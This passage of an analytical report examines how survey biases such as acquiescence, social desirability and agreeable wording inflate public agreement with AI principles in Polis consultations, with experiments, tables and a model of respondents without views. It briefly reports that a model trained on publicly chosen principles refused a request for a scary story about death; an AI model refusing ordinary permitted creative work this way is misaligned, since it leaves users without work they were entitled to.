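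| Trump refused to say at the third debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% | 21 |
| Regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 12 |

The claim about accepting election results is the closest to an AI principle, because it is a "should" statement that most people approve of. Taken alone, the 80 per cent figure would suggest a broad consensus and the 52 per cent figure a bare majority. An earlier study had found that 87 per cent of Americans believed early in the pandemic that hand washing and social distancing helped to prevent the spread of viruses, and interpreted this as a success for public health messaging. Hill and Roberts found a similar gap, of 20 points, when they asked about hand washing in both versions.

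These gaps reflect more than acquiescence. Disagreeing with "candidates need not accept the outcome" involves a double negative, which some people will have misread. The reversed statement is also not an exact opposite, since someone who thinks that a loser should normally concede but may go to court first could reasonably agree with both versions. On one question, about whether American officials had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, the gap was 12.5 points in the opposite direction, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they had phrased the reversal badly. When they repeated the analysis on the 35 questions where the reversal did little more than add or remove "not", the bias was, if anything, slightly larger. Loose paraphrasing was therefore not the main cause, though misreading the "not" could still have contributed.

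The 28-point gap should also not be read as 28 points of false support because the habit of agreeing can hide real support. Suppose a man who believes that losers should concede presses "agree" on everything. His answer to the original statement matches his view, and only his answer to the reversed statement is wrong. So when most people hold the view, most of the gap comes from the reversed version. Hill and Roberts propose a correction that amounts to taking the midpoint, here 66 per cent. It assumes that the habit adds as much to measured support in one version as it takes away in the other, which they say is untested. For a statement that nearly everyone accepts, the correction probably lowers the estimate too much.

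Hill and Roberts found larger gaps among very conservative and very liberal respondents, younger people and those who did badly on numerical problems. Chinese respondents generally showed larger gaps than American ones, perhaps because many of their questions concerned unfamiliar American conspiracy theories. Their gap was 43 points on whether Barack Obama was born abroad. This pattern fits satisficing, as does the tendency for longer and more complicated questions of fact to show larger gaps. But some of the largest American gaps were on heated political subjects, where people should have had firm views, and paying people for accurate answers did not remove the effect. Hill and Roberts offer these patterns as speculation, since they had not designed the surveys to explain why some questions were affected more than others.

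They also reported that people with less education acquiesced more, as survey researchers had long believed. *The American Voter* (1960), by Converse and three co-authors, had examined psychologists' finding that less educated Americans were more authoritarian. The psychologists' scale counted agreement with its statements as authoritarian, and less educated people had scored higher only because they agreed more. However, the newer data on education and acquiescence contained a mistake.

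### Careless and dishonest respondents

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that 14 of the 2,055 people in the December 2020 survey had an education value of −3105. Lucid, the online platform that supplied the respondents, used this code for "None of the above", but the analysis had treated it as an amount of schooling. Without those 14 people the result reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. Hill and Roberts promptly published a correction.

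Cruz and colleagues suspected that many of the respondents who reported postgraduate degrees did not have them. People who answer surveys for money sometimes invent a rare characteristic, and those who lie about a degree are unlikely to read the questions carefully. In August 2025 they therefore repeated the experiment with 2,193 respondents on the same platform, which now belongs to Cint, and 3,036 on a better panel, Bovitz–Forthright, which could check the education people reported against its own records.

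The average gap between the two versions was about 15 points in the original data, about 12 on Lucid/Cint and about 5 on the better panel, where education made no difference. If the panels differed only in respondent quality, about three-fifths of the gap on Lucid/Cint came from people who were not answering properly.

One of the new questions was about the rumour, from the 2024 presidential campaign, that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Some respondents read that the city manager had confirmed receiving credible reports of this, and others that he had denied it. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. On Lucid/Cint, it made a difference of nearly 25 points, but only among people who claimed a postgraduate degree.

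The experiment also included a short passage about stadium licences, with three questions to test whether people had read it. About 41 per cent of the Lucid/Cint respondents got all three right, compared with 66 per cent on the better panel. For a Lucid/Cint respondent with average education, the regression coefficients imply a gap of roughly 17 points if they got none right, 13 if they got some right and 9 if they got all three right. Attention clearly matters, but even the Lucid/Cint respondents who got all three right showed a larger gap than the better panel did. Cruz and colleagues conclude that attention checks alone can't make up for a poor sample.

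The figures of 80 and 52 per cent for accepting election results came from the Lucid survey, and the new experiment did not repeat that question. If the gap between them shrank in the same proportion as the average gap, it would fall from 28 points to about ten. The finding on ideology also calls for caution, because "very conservative" and "very liberal" are uncommon answers that careless or dishonest respondents might pick. The new experiment tested for this problem only with education.

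Cruz and colleagues also varied whether people could answer "Not sure". On the better panel, the gap was largest when this option was available, although one would expect it to reduce acquiescence by letting people without an answer avoid choosing a side. This could happen if "Not sure" attracted more people away from "False" than from "True". Someone with vague doubts about a claim can say they aren't sure, while someone who vaguely goes along with it just says yes. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from a secondary analysis, but the result is a reason not to assume that offering "Not sure" protects a survey from habitual agreement.

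### Questions whose options name the answers

Researchers can avoid the agree/disagree format. For example, they can ask people whether their health is excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues call such options item-specific. They point out that the agree/disagree version adds a step, because the respondent has to work out how good her health is and then convert that into a degree of agreement with the statement. The conversion can go wrong even when respondents aren't saying yes out of habit. A person who disagrees that he is "generally" happy may be miserable, or he may be happy all the time and think "generally" is too weak. Similarly, a person could reject "AI should usually tell the truth" because she thinks it always should.

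Saris and colleagues compared the formats in the European Social Survey, a large study based on face-to-face interviews in many countries. In one experiment, people in 14 countries said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, random groups said how far they agreed that doctors "usually" do this, or that they "rarely" do. Each person also answered two other questions about doctors in the same formats, which made it possible to separate the opinion from the habits that people bring to a format. The model is

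$Y=hT+e,\qquad T=vF+mM$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $F$ is the opinion, $M$ is the person's characteristic way of using that format, $e$ is random error, and $T$ is the answer without the random error. When the variables are standardized, $h^2$ is the question's reliability, $v^2$ is its validity, and the product $q^2=h^2v^2$ is its quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in opinion.

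For the question about discussing treatment, the average quality was 0.74 with item-specific options, 0.37 for agreeing with "usually" and 0.20 for agreeing with "rarely". So in the agree/disagree versions, most of the variation between people came from something other than what they thought about doctors. Much of the loss was in validity, which was 1 for the item-specific version and 0.62 and 0.41 for the agree/disagree versions. Acquiescence would lower validity in this way, because a person who tends to say yes will do so on all three questions. Saris and colleagues note that other habits in using a scale would have the same effect.

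The item-specific version was not always better. On whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, its quality was only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for agreeing with "usually", probably because patients have no way of knowing. A better format can't help when people have nothing to base an opinion on. In another experiment, on people's own jobs, options from "not at all true" to "very true" had a quality of about 0.6, against 0.8 for item-specific ones. Their validity was nearly perfect, though, so the loss came from random error rather than acquiescence.

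These results don't show how many points of agreement the format adds. Quality measures how well answers separate people who think differently, and a question could do that badly without inflating total agreement. But the results have influenced practice. The American National Election Study had already rewritten some of its questions along these lines when *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) tested the remedy.

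Item-specific questions have a weakness too, because researchers have to choose the options. Hill and Roberts took a true-or-false question on whether Obama's health care law had set up "death panels" to decide who gets treatment, and replaced it with a choice of three descriptions of the law. About a fifth of the people who had earlier endorsed the death panel claim now chose a different false option, that the law had nationalised health care. Across the three rumours they tested both ways, neither format consistently gave the lower level of belief.

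### Ukraine and the human rights convention

YouGov measured the effect on an ordinary political opinion in Britain in 2023. It asked random groups in one survey different questions about government help for Ukraine. Of those asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22 per cent agreed. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference, with 24 per cent agreeing. When the choices were that the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17 per cent chose "too little".

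The agree/disagree format therefore added five to seven points, on a subject where most people had a view. Part of this may not be acquiescence, because the item-specific question included "about the right amount", and some people who faintly felt that the government could do more may have recognised that as their actual position. Either way, a report based on the agree/disagree answers would have shown roughly a third more dissatisfaction with the government. Adding "or disagree" changed nothing, so a balanced question does not seem to be enough to remove the effect.

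In a separate survey, YouGov tested leading wording, which gives the respondent a reason to take one side, on the European Convention on Human Rights, an international treaty that some British politicians want to leave. Thirty-eight per cent agreed with a statement that the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out of the country", while 61 per cent agreed with one that it should remain so that everyone could enjoy strict legal protection of their rights. On a neutral question, 20 per cent favoured leaving and 48 per cent favoured remaining. Leading wording appeared to add 18 points to support for leaving and 13 points to support for remaining.

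YouGov concludes that leading wording distorts results far more than acquiescence does. That is probably right, but the comparison is imperfect. Both leading versions were agree/disagree statements and the neutral question was not, so the 18- and 13-point differences include whatever the format added. The topics also differed. According to YouGov, about a quarter of people typically say they don't know whether Britain should leave the convention, compared with one in six on whether it should send fighter jets to Ukraine. People with weaker opinions are presumably easier to sway by any method. The convention test does show that attaching a reason to a statement can win many people over, and that this worked in both directions on the same population.

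### Polls on pausing AI

Support for a pause in AI development hardly changed when YouGov varied the wording of its question. In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and others signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. In April, YouGov polled 1,000 Americans about a six-month pause, randomly giving each third of the sample a different version of the question. When the question included no arguments, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it. Support was 61 per cent when the question mentioned the letter and its reference to "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60 per cent when it mentioned both the letter and its critics, who said that it overstated the risks and threatened great benefits.

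The test was too small to show that opinions on AI are immune to wording. Each version had only about 330 respondents, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of seven or eight points. An effect as large as the one on Ukraine could have gone undetected. The test also measured the effect of arguments, not acquiescence, since all three versions asked whether people would "support or oppose" the pause.

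YouGov had asked the question that mentions the letter once before, in a poll of 20,810 people shortly after the letter came out, and found 69 per cent in favour. Support therefore changed by eight points between two polls with the same wording, twice the largest difference between the wordings. The news had changed between the two polls, and the earlier one had asked its questions in a different order.

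Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 Americans in the same month. The question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand, briefly gave the opposing view of "other" technology leaders, and offered a neutral answer. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of the public supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent did not know. It suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but it also drew respondents from a different online pool and used a different method to adjust the results to the population, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

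Rethink Priorities found 70 per cent in favour of a federal AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, while a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found 55 per cent with a very similar question. Neither poll randomised the wording, so we can't tell from them why the results differed. Supporters of the pause, though, outnumbered opponents by at least two to one however pollsters worded the question. Rethink Priorities still warned that the subject was probably new to most respondents and that its questions might be measuring "pseudo-opinions", its word for what Converse called nonattitudes.

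### Voting on Polis

None of these experiments used Polis, so we can only estimate the size of the effect there by reasoning about how people vote on it. The 2023 experiment had several features that invite acquiescence. Its participants came from a commercial survey panel, and people who take surveys for money have a reason to rush. The two multiple-choice screening questions may even have favoured careless people, because anyone who ticked every answer would have got in if candidates could tick as many as they liked. The team later removed some participants as invalid, which would have helped.

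The task was repetitive. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one, and most statements were single sentences beginning "The AI should", with the same three buttons each time. Polis also favours statements that others have already approved, so a participant who was getting tired would have seen a long run of statements worth agreeing with.

The consultation also did not show reversed statements to random groups, and it would be hard to make up for this afterwards. Even if participants had happened to submit two statements with opposite meanings, each person voted on only a small part of the list. Only about 15 to 20 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements, which is too few to estimate how many people agree with contradictory rules.

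Other features work against acquiescence. There was no interviewer to please. Most of the statements came from other members of the public, so participants had less reason to defer to them than to a researcher's opinion, although the people who invited them were going to train a chatbot on the results. The statements were short, and Hill and Roberts saw signs that longer and more complicated factual questions produce more bias. The screening selected people who said they had recently talked and read about AI. If they were telling the truth, they probably cared more about the subject than a general sample would.

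The participants also rejected many statements. The lowest consensus score, 0.04, corresponds to about 20 per cent agreement in each group. If a third of the participants had pressed "Agree" on everything, no statement could have scored that low in both groups. This rules out blind agreement on a large scale, but some participants may still have agreed with anything that sounded reasonable and paid attention only when a statement annoyed them.

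The effect of the pass button is harder to judge. It gives people without a view an honest answer, but passing lowers the GAC only if they would otherwise have agreed. Switching from "Disagree" to "Pass" leaves it unchanged. If an opt-out mostly attracts doubters, as the result on the better panel may indicate, the button protects the consensus score less than one would think. The low pass rate in 2023 is consistent with this.

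Acquiescence might also affect the opinion groups. People who say yes to nearly everything vote alike, so Polis would place them close together on its map, and a cluster could consist partly of people who share a habit of agreeing rather than an opinion. Saris and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in survey data, where a shared format made answers to separate questions correlate. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates reduces this problem, since a statement would score well only if the more critical group also agreed with it.

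The better panel's five-point gap between opposite versions of a statement is probably the best single guide to the size of the effect among attentive respondents. If the gap is split evenly between the two versions, the format would inflate agreement with a typical statement by two or three points. The inflation might be six or seven points among careless respondents, and it should be smaller than either figure for a statement that most people do believe. This evidence concerns factual claims and political opinions, and answers about AI principles could differ. Still, the effect would have to be far larger than any measured on a good panel to produce 95 per cent agreement from an evenly divided public.

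A few percentage points of agreement can still decide which statements become training principles. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in both groups is roughly at the 2023 cut-off, but with 82 per cent its GAC would be 0.67, below the median of all 275 statements. Because the team selected statements by rank, inflated agreement could affect the selection only if the inflation varied between statements. The evidence suggests that acquiescence does vary, and that it tends to be greater when people are unsure what they are being asked. If so, a technical rule that puzzled many participants could have gained more from acquiescence than a plain rule did, and taken the plain rule's place on the list.

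## Why does almost nobody reject a statement such as "AI should be unbiased"?

Habitual agreement probably adds only a few percentage points to the consensus on AI principles, so most of a 95 per cent majority must come from something else. One candidate is social desirability bias, which leads voters to hide unflattering opinions. Another is wording so agreeable that voters have nothing to object to, and therefore nothing to hide. Giving people more privacy can reduce social desirability bias but not the effect of agreeable wording.

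### Looking good to others and to oneself

In 1960, the psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a questionnaire for detecting people who give flattering answers about themselves. Its 33 true-or-false statements describe either conduct that everybody approves of but few people manage, such as thoroughly investigating every candidate before voting, or common failings that few people can honestly deny. Someone who claims many of these virtues is probably making himself look better than he is. Crowne and Marlowe thought such people had a strong need for approval.

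The psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that social desirability scales mix two tendencies: impression management, which is deliberately giving other people a good picture of oneself, and self-deception, which is sincerely believing a picture that is too good. When he compared public answers with anonymous ones, anonymity lowered impression management scores more than self-deception scores. Someone who wants to please the researchers by agreeing that AI should be unbiased may stop agreeing if nobody can identify him, whereas someone who agrees because he likes to think of himself as fair will still do so.

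Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide in surveys. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, explain the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read one random group a list of four ordinary campaign events, such as politicians putting up posters nearby, and asked how many had happened to them, but not which. Another group heard the same list plus a fifth item, voting for a party or politician because of a gift of money. The first group averaged 1.73 and the second 1.96. The difference implies that about 23 per cent had sold their vote, clearly more than admitted it when asked directly. When the fifth item was only about receiving money, the list and the direct question gave similar results, so people seem to have hidden that the money influenced them but not that they took it.

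This privacy makes estimates much less precise. With 2,000 respondents and typical lists, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision.

Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases where researchers had expected people to misreport. The difference was typically under 10 points. When asked directly, people understated vote buying by about 8 points and overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find that the average difference was close to zero for prejudice about race, religion and sexual orientation. For race, people even admitted to slightly more prejudice when asked directly than in list experiments.

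Blair and colleagues' results on prejudice are reassuring about taking votes on bias at face value, but there are three reasons for caution. Most list experiments are small, so the researchers say only that average biases as large as 10 or 15 points are unlikely in most cases. The method hides answers only from the interviewer, so it can't detect self-deception. And the average for race combines types of question with different results. In a 1994 American survey, people understated their racial views by about 10 points on questions of policy, while on interracial dating and a black family moving in next door the difference was about 10 points in the other direction. A rule about what AI should do for disadvantaged people is more like a policy question.

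One would also expect people to overstate their approval of AI principles, and the bias is larger in such cases. It averaged 12 points across the 68 studies in which researchers had predicted overstatement. But 21 of those studies were about authoritarian governments, where the wrong answer can put a person in prison, and others were about whether people had voted.

Blair and colleagues assume that each person has a true view, which their answer may or may not match. Someone with no attitude on the issue has no such view, so their answer can't be compared with one.

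### What an anonymous vote leaves to hide

In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded that misreporting on subjects such as drug use and abortion is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is designed. They found that 30 to 70 per cent of people whose clinical tests confirmed drug use understated it. People generally admit more when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when they answer an interviewer. Blair and colleagues could not check this pattern in their own data because researchers tended to use different methods for different topics.

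According to Blair and colleagues, a question produces social desirability bias only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have a person or group in mind, possibly himself. He must also believe that they could learn his answer, that they prefer a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for him.

These conditions mostly weren't met in the 2023 vote. There was no interviewer, and Huang and colleagues identified participants only by a random number. They told participants that they wanted an AI that behaved in line with the public's values, which doesn't suggest a preference for any particular answer. Some participants may have suspected that the panel company could link their votes to their names, but it is hard to see what they would have feared from that. If most participants were trying to look good, it could only have been to themselves.

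Few voters can have been hiding an embarrassing opinion, even from themselves, when they agreed that "AI should be unbiased". To do so, a person would have to want a chatbot that they themselves consider biased. Someone who wants a chatbot to make up for past discrimination considers that fair, and someone who wants it to defend traditional values probably considers that fair too.

Statements about racism, disability and marginalised groups are more prone to social desirability bias. The Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology writes in its *Tipsheet* (2020) that many people with racist or sexist attitudes know that others disapprove of those attitudes. It also writes that people are more likely to skip sensitive questions, so some people on Polis may pass because they are uncomfortable.

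The team's published votes allow a rough check on whether social pressure produced most of the consensus. If it had, one would expect the sensitive statements to have received the most agreement. "The AI should be reliable", which hardly anybody would need to support to protect their reputation, got 96 per cent. Three statements about accessibility and understanding for disabled people got between 91 and 94 per cent, and "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" got 87 per cent, with 9 per cent of voters disagreeing. "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" got only 55 per cent. More than a quarter of voters disagreed with it, and 18 per cent passed. Some of those passes may have been polite refusals, but they still lowered the statement's GAC.

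Real support for these statements may differ, so the comparison can't be used to measure the bias. A moderate bias wouldn't have changed the outcome for the disability statements. The lowest-scoring of the three, "The AI should be understanding of people with disabilities", had a GAC of 0.83. If social pressure had added five percentage points to agreement in each opinion group, the score without it would have been 0.74, still above the cut-off of 0.723. If it had added ten, the score would have been 0.66 and the statement would not have qualified.

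### Words that already contain a judgement

The words "biased", "harmful" and "toxic" describe something and condemn it at the same time. Calling an answer biased means that it leans one way and shouldn't. "AI should be biased" therefore sounds like a contradiction, and a voter who supported it would seem to have misunderstood the word. People can argue about a sentence such as "AI should give more weight to the interests of poorer users" because it describes a way of leaning without condemning it.

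The usual check for acquiescence is to reverse the statement. If 95 per cent of one group agreed that AI should be unbiased and 95 per cent of another disagreed that it should be biased, a survey researcher could rightly conclude that habitual agreement had played no part. But an AI developer would have learned little more than that people use "biased" as a criticism.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Allen Edwards showed how strongly the appeal of a statement predicts agreement with it. He asked one group of people to rate how desirable various traits were, and another group to say whether the same traits described them. Across 140 statements, the correlation between a trait's average rating and the share of people who claimed it was 0.87, so someone who had seen only the ratings could have predicted the answers quite well. Edwards discussed the result at length in *The Social Desirability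 Variable in Personality Assessment and Research* (1957). It doesn't prove that people were lying, because a desirable trait may also be common, and most people may really be considerate.

Something similar happened in the 2023 consultation. Huang and colleagues marked eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, including those on marginalised communities, free speech and individual liberty. In the published votes, none of the eight reached the 0.723 cut-off, while nine of the other 13 did. The researchers had predicted fairly well where consensus would appear just by reading the statements. The vote isn't worthless, but much of the consensus was foreseeable from the choice of statements, and organisers could produce as much or as little of it as they liked by choosing different ones.

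Using a word that people approve of doesn't guarantee agreement, though. For one of the eight statements, "The AI should act in support of democracy", 66 per cent of voters agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. Nearly all American politicians praise democracy, but this statement would give a chatbot a political role.

Political scientists call an issue with only one respectable side a valence issue. Donald Stokes, who co-wrote *The American Voter* with Converse, criticised theories of elections in 1963 for treating every issue as a position issue, meaning a line along which voters and parties take up positions. On a valence issue, all voters want the same thing, and parties compete to persuade them that they will deliver it. Stokes gave the example of corruption in the 1952 election, when the Republicans attacked the Democrats over it but nobody campaigned in favour of it.

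"AI should be unbiased" is a valence issue: any developer can promise it, and the dispute is over whose product deserves the description. "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" is a position issue, because people disagree about the goal itself. Consultations include both kinds. The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports a Polis vote by 61 people attending a conference in Oxford. Of those who voted on whether people should always be able to reach a real person when using government services, 97 per cent agreed and nobody disagreed. On whether companies should help workers replaced by AI, 43 per cent agreed and 43 per cent disagreed. The voters were conference guests and each statement got only about 28 votes on average, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

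The statement about reaching a real person also shows why Stokes insisted on finding out from voters which kind of issue something is, instead of reasoning it out beforehand. An official could oppose the statement by arguing that a good automated service would be cheaper and faster than a telephone queue, but nobody at this conference opposed it.

### Can a sensible person defend the opposite?

To help judge whether a statement excludes much, one can think of the most reasonable rule that would conflict with it and ask whether a sensible, informed person could defend that rule. If so, a developer can learn something from agreement with the statement, because the people who agreed have turned down a real alternative.

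People can reasonably reject a rule against persuasion, even though it sounds neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) argues that a news bot that could never change its users' views would be dysfunctional, because it would have to avoid repeating any good argument. In the 2023 vote, 72 per cent agreed that "The AI should not try to sway opinion", and those who disagreed or passed may have had a similar thought.

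Applied to ten of the statements from 2023, the test gives the following results. The shares are rounded, and the statements are shortened.

| The AI should… | Agree | Disagree | Pass | A case for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be reliable | 96% | 2% | 2% | None |
| cite its sources when possible | 95% | 4% | 1% | Citations clutter a quick answer |
| ask for clarification if unsure | 93% | 5% | 2% | A good guess saves the user time |
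| be objective and unbiased regardless of topic | 91% | 7% | 2% | None, as worded |
| always reflect both sides of the political spectrum | 86% | 9% | 5% | One side may have much better evidence |
| never give information unless very confident | 86% | 9% | 5% | An uncertain answer can help if it comes with a warning |
| always do the right thing | 85% | 6% | 9% | None |
| not try to sway opinion | 72% | 14% | 14% | Good arguments ought to change minds |
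| act in support of democracy | 66% | 20% | 14% | A chatbot should stay out of politics |
| not give financial advice | 44% | 44% | 12% | Many people can't afford an adviser |

Agreeable wording does not fully explain high agreement. If it did, "always do the right thing" should have ranked near the top, but it did worse than the rule on citing sources. An unusually large share of voters also passed on it, perhaps because they found it uninformative. The rules on sources and clarification each had more than 90 per cent support, although each has a reasonable alternative. Near-unanimous support therefore does not prove that a statement is empty, and a developer could reasonably treat the vote on sources as an instruction.

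Roughly six of the 75 principles in Anthropic's published list exclude almost nothing, though sorting them takes some judgement and another reader would classify several differently. These six include principles asking for the response with "the most good qualities", the most "worthwhile" or "acceptable" response, or one that is "as smart as possible". A grader model that has to pick the more acceptable of two responses can only apply whatever standard of acceptability it already has.

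Between 20 and 25 principles have an opposite that a sensible person could defend. One is that the model should encourage users to look at other sources and not rely on it alone, which some people would find tiresome when they only want a recipe. Another is that it should prefer responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer, but a student revising for an exam may want just one. The principles on obeying the law, being concise, identifying itself as an AI and showing manners "in every scenario" also have defensible opposites. So does the principle of choosing the "least scary" response, although it looks harmless on the list. When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public's principles for a very scary story about death, it refused. The model trained on Anthropic's own principles, which did not include that principle, wrote the story.

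The remaining 45 or so rely on words such as "unbiased", "harmful", "toxic", "fair" and "respectful". Nobody would defend the opposite as worded, but these principles do rule out some responses, such as those almost everyone would call toxic. They don't settle the cases people argue about, such as whether a harsh but accurate description of a religious practice is toxic.

A principle that fails the test can still be useful for training. Nobody sensible defends an AI that endorses torture or slavery, but a language model might endorse them, and a rule against it could prevent that. A vote on such a principle adds little, because the developer could have written the rule without asking anyone. The test also depends on who counts as sensible. Some people believe a chatbot should never discuss self-harm in any detail, while some health workers would defend giving practical advice on reducing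 the danger.

Both the public and AI developers use agreeable wording. The constitution that Anthropic's employees compiled, for example, contains the word "harmless" six times, and one of its principles is to identify which response shows "less harmful and more acceptable behavior".

Automated methods for writing constitutions may also favour such wording. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds a constitution partly from people's general statements of their values. The method represents each candidate statement as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and scores the most central statements highest, as a rough substitute for consensus. The most central statements will often be very general, so the method risks selecting ones that nobody could oppose. It draws its other principles from people's reasons for preferring one response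 to another, and these may well be more specific.

### Agreement that people mean

People may, however, endorse a value because they hold it. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared values in more than 50 countries, using people's ratings of how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives. Nearly everywhere, the most important were benevolence (caring for the people one is close to), self-direction, and universalism, which includes equality and social justice. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. They combined the samples into a common order of priority, and 83 per cent of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.80 with it.

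Schwartz and Bardi's findings are good evidence that a large majority can sincerely dislike unfair treatment. A habit of approving of everything couldn't produce the pattern by itself, because the findings concern the order of the values, not how highly people rated them overall. But a shared idea of which values one ought to hold might produce it, so the findings don't completely rule out social desirability.

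Evidence about AI points the same way. In Verasight's *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased*, a survey from September 2023, 2,000 adults had to pick what mattered most when government uses AI. An unbiased system was the most common choice, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 27 per cent. Participants in the Polis vote also raised the subject themselves. After moderators removed duplicates, Huang and colleagues still counted ten statements about objectivity or bias, including "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". A seed statement about balancing both sides of political issues may have prompted some of these, but writing a statement takes more effort than pressing a button, and Converse found that people who brought up an issue unprompted gave more stable answers about it.

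People can sincerely agree on a value and still disagree about what it requires. Of those who voted, 91 per cent agreed that the AI should be objective and unbiased on every topic, but 58 per cent agreed that it should "actively address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases". If the two sets of voters were alike, at least 33 per cent agreed with the first statement but not the second. Another participant proposed that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, but too few people agreed for the statement to pass. Its author probably considers those principles a bias, and some of the people who voted against it probably think the principles remove bias, yet all of them could sincerely agree that "AI should be unbiased".

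## How much of a 95 per cent agreement could come from people without a view?

A table of votes doesn't show which people have no view, but the total number of "Agree" votes limits how many there could be. That limit depends on how readily people without a view agree. The model in this section and the estimates drawn from it are this report's own.

### Counting the people who did not agree

Let $h$ be the share of voters who are holders, $q$ the share of holders who agree with the statement, and $a$ the rate at which non-holders agree with it. The observed agreement is then

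$A=hq+(1-h)a$

The organisers of a consultation know only $A$, so they can't work out the other three numbers. They can work out the most extreme case, in which every holder agrees ($q=1$) and everyone who did not agree is a non-holder. Since a share $1-a$ of the non-holders do not agree,

$1-h\le\dfrac{1-A}{1-a}$

Suppose 1,000 people vote and 950 agree. If people without a view flip a coin, at most 50 of them agreed by chance to match the 50 voters who did not agree, so at most 100 voters, or 10 per cent, had no view. If people without a view agree eight times in ten, as many as 250 voters could have had no view, and if they agree nine times in ten, as many as 500. If they agree 95 per cent of the time, all 1,000 could have had no view.

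The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives these maximum shares of non-holders:

| How often non-holders agree | 98% agreement | 95% agreement | 91% agreement | 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 90% | No limit |
| 95% | 40% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the 2023 experiment, the highest consensus score corresponded to roughly 98 per cent agreement and the cut-off to roughly 85 per cent. The rule that AI should be objective and unbiased regardless of topic got 91 per cent.

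Random answers can't produce near-unanimity, but a strong shared tendency to choose "agree" can. If half the voters have no view on a statement with 95 per cent agreement, at least nine in ten of that half must have agreed with it.

The figures in the table are upper limits. The real shares are probably lower because some holders usually disagree too. If 3 per cent of holders reject a statement that 95 per cent of voters accept, and non-holders agree 80 per cent of the time, non-holders make up 12 per cent of voters rather than 25 per cent.

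Nobody seems to have measured $a$ for an AI principle, and it probably varies widely between statements. It could be close to one half for an obscure rule about software, but it could well be above 0.9 for "AI should be unbiased", since someone who has never thought about chatbots still knows that "biased" is a criticism. So the limit is probably loosest for the statements with the most agreeable wording, including many near the top of the ranking.

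The share of voters who passed also limits how many could have lacked a view. If a share $r$ of non-holders pass, they account for $(1-h)r$ of all votes, which can't exceed the total share of passes. Only 2 per cent passed on the rule about being objective and unbiased. In Converse's panel, about 80 in 100 people had no genuine opinion on the question about electric power and housing, and up to 35 of them said so, which makes $r$ about 0.44. At that rate, fewer than 5 per cent of the Polis voters lacked a view on the rule. If only one non-holder in ten passes, the limit is 20 per cent, and if only one in fifty passes, there is no limit.

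A rate as high as Converse's seems unlikely on Polis, where participants had only a pass button and no interviewer to tell them they needn't have an opinion. More importantly, someone who forms an opinion while reading the sentence doesn't feel they lack one, so has no reason to pass.

### Adding a reversed statement

A split-ballot experiment with a reversed statement narrows the range. Suppose that a share $B$ of the other random group agree with the reversed statement. If nobody passes, holders answer the two versions consistently, and non-holders agree with both at the same rate $a$, then

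$B=h(1-q)+(1-h)a$

Subtracting one result from the other removes the non-holders, because they add equally to both:

$A-B=h(2q-1)$

Adding the results removes the holders, because each holder agrees with exactly one of the two versions:

$A+B-1=(1-h)(2a-1)$

The difference therefore measures how far people who hold a view and agree outnumber those who hold a view and disagree. The sum minus one measures acquiescence.

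Suppose that 90 per cent agree with a statement and 40 per cent agree with its opposite. The difference is 0.50, and since $2q-1$ can't be more than 1, at least half the voters are holders. The sum minus one is 0.30, so by the same reasoning at least 30 per cent are non-holders. So $h$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. If $h$ is 0.5, every holder agrees with the original statement and non-holders agree with each statement 80 per cent of the time. If $h$ is 0.7, 86 per cent of holders agree with the original statement and non-holders always agree with both. Without the reversed statement, 90 per cent agreement would be compatible with any value of $h$.

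Hill and Roberts, and then Cruz and colleagues, reported this quantity, $A+B-1$, as the gap between opposite versions of a question. It averaged about 5 points on the better of Cruz and colleagues' two panels. If an AI principle with 95 per cent agreement had a gap of that size, 10 per cent of people would agree with its opposite, and between 85 and 95 per cent of respondents would hold a view. With the worse panel's 12-point gap, the range would be 78 to 88 per cent. The comparison is rough because Cruz and colleagues' questions were mostly about politics and offered some people a "Not sure" option, but on these figures a large majority would have a view.

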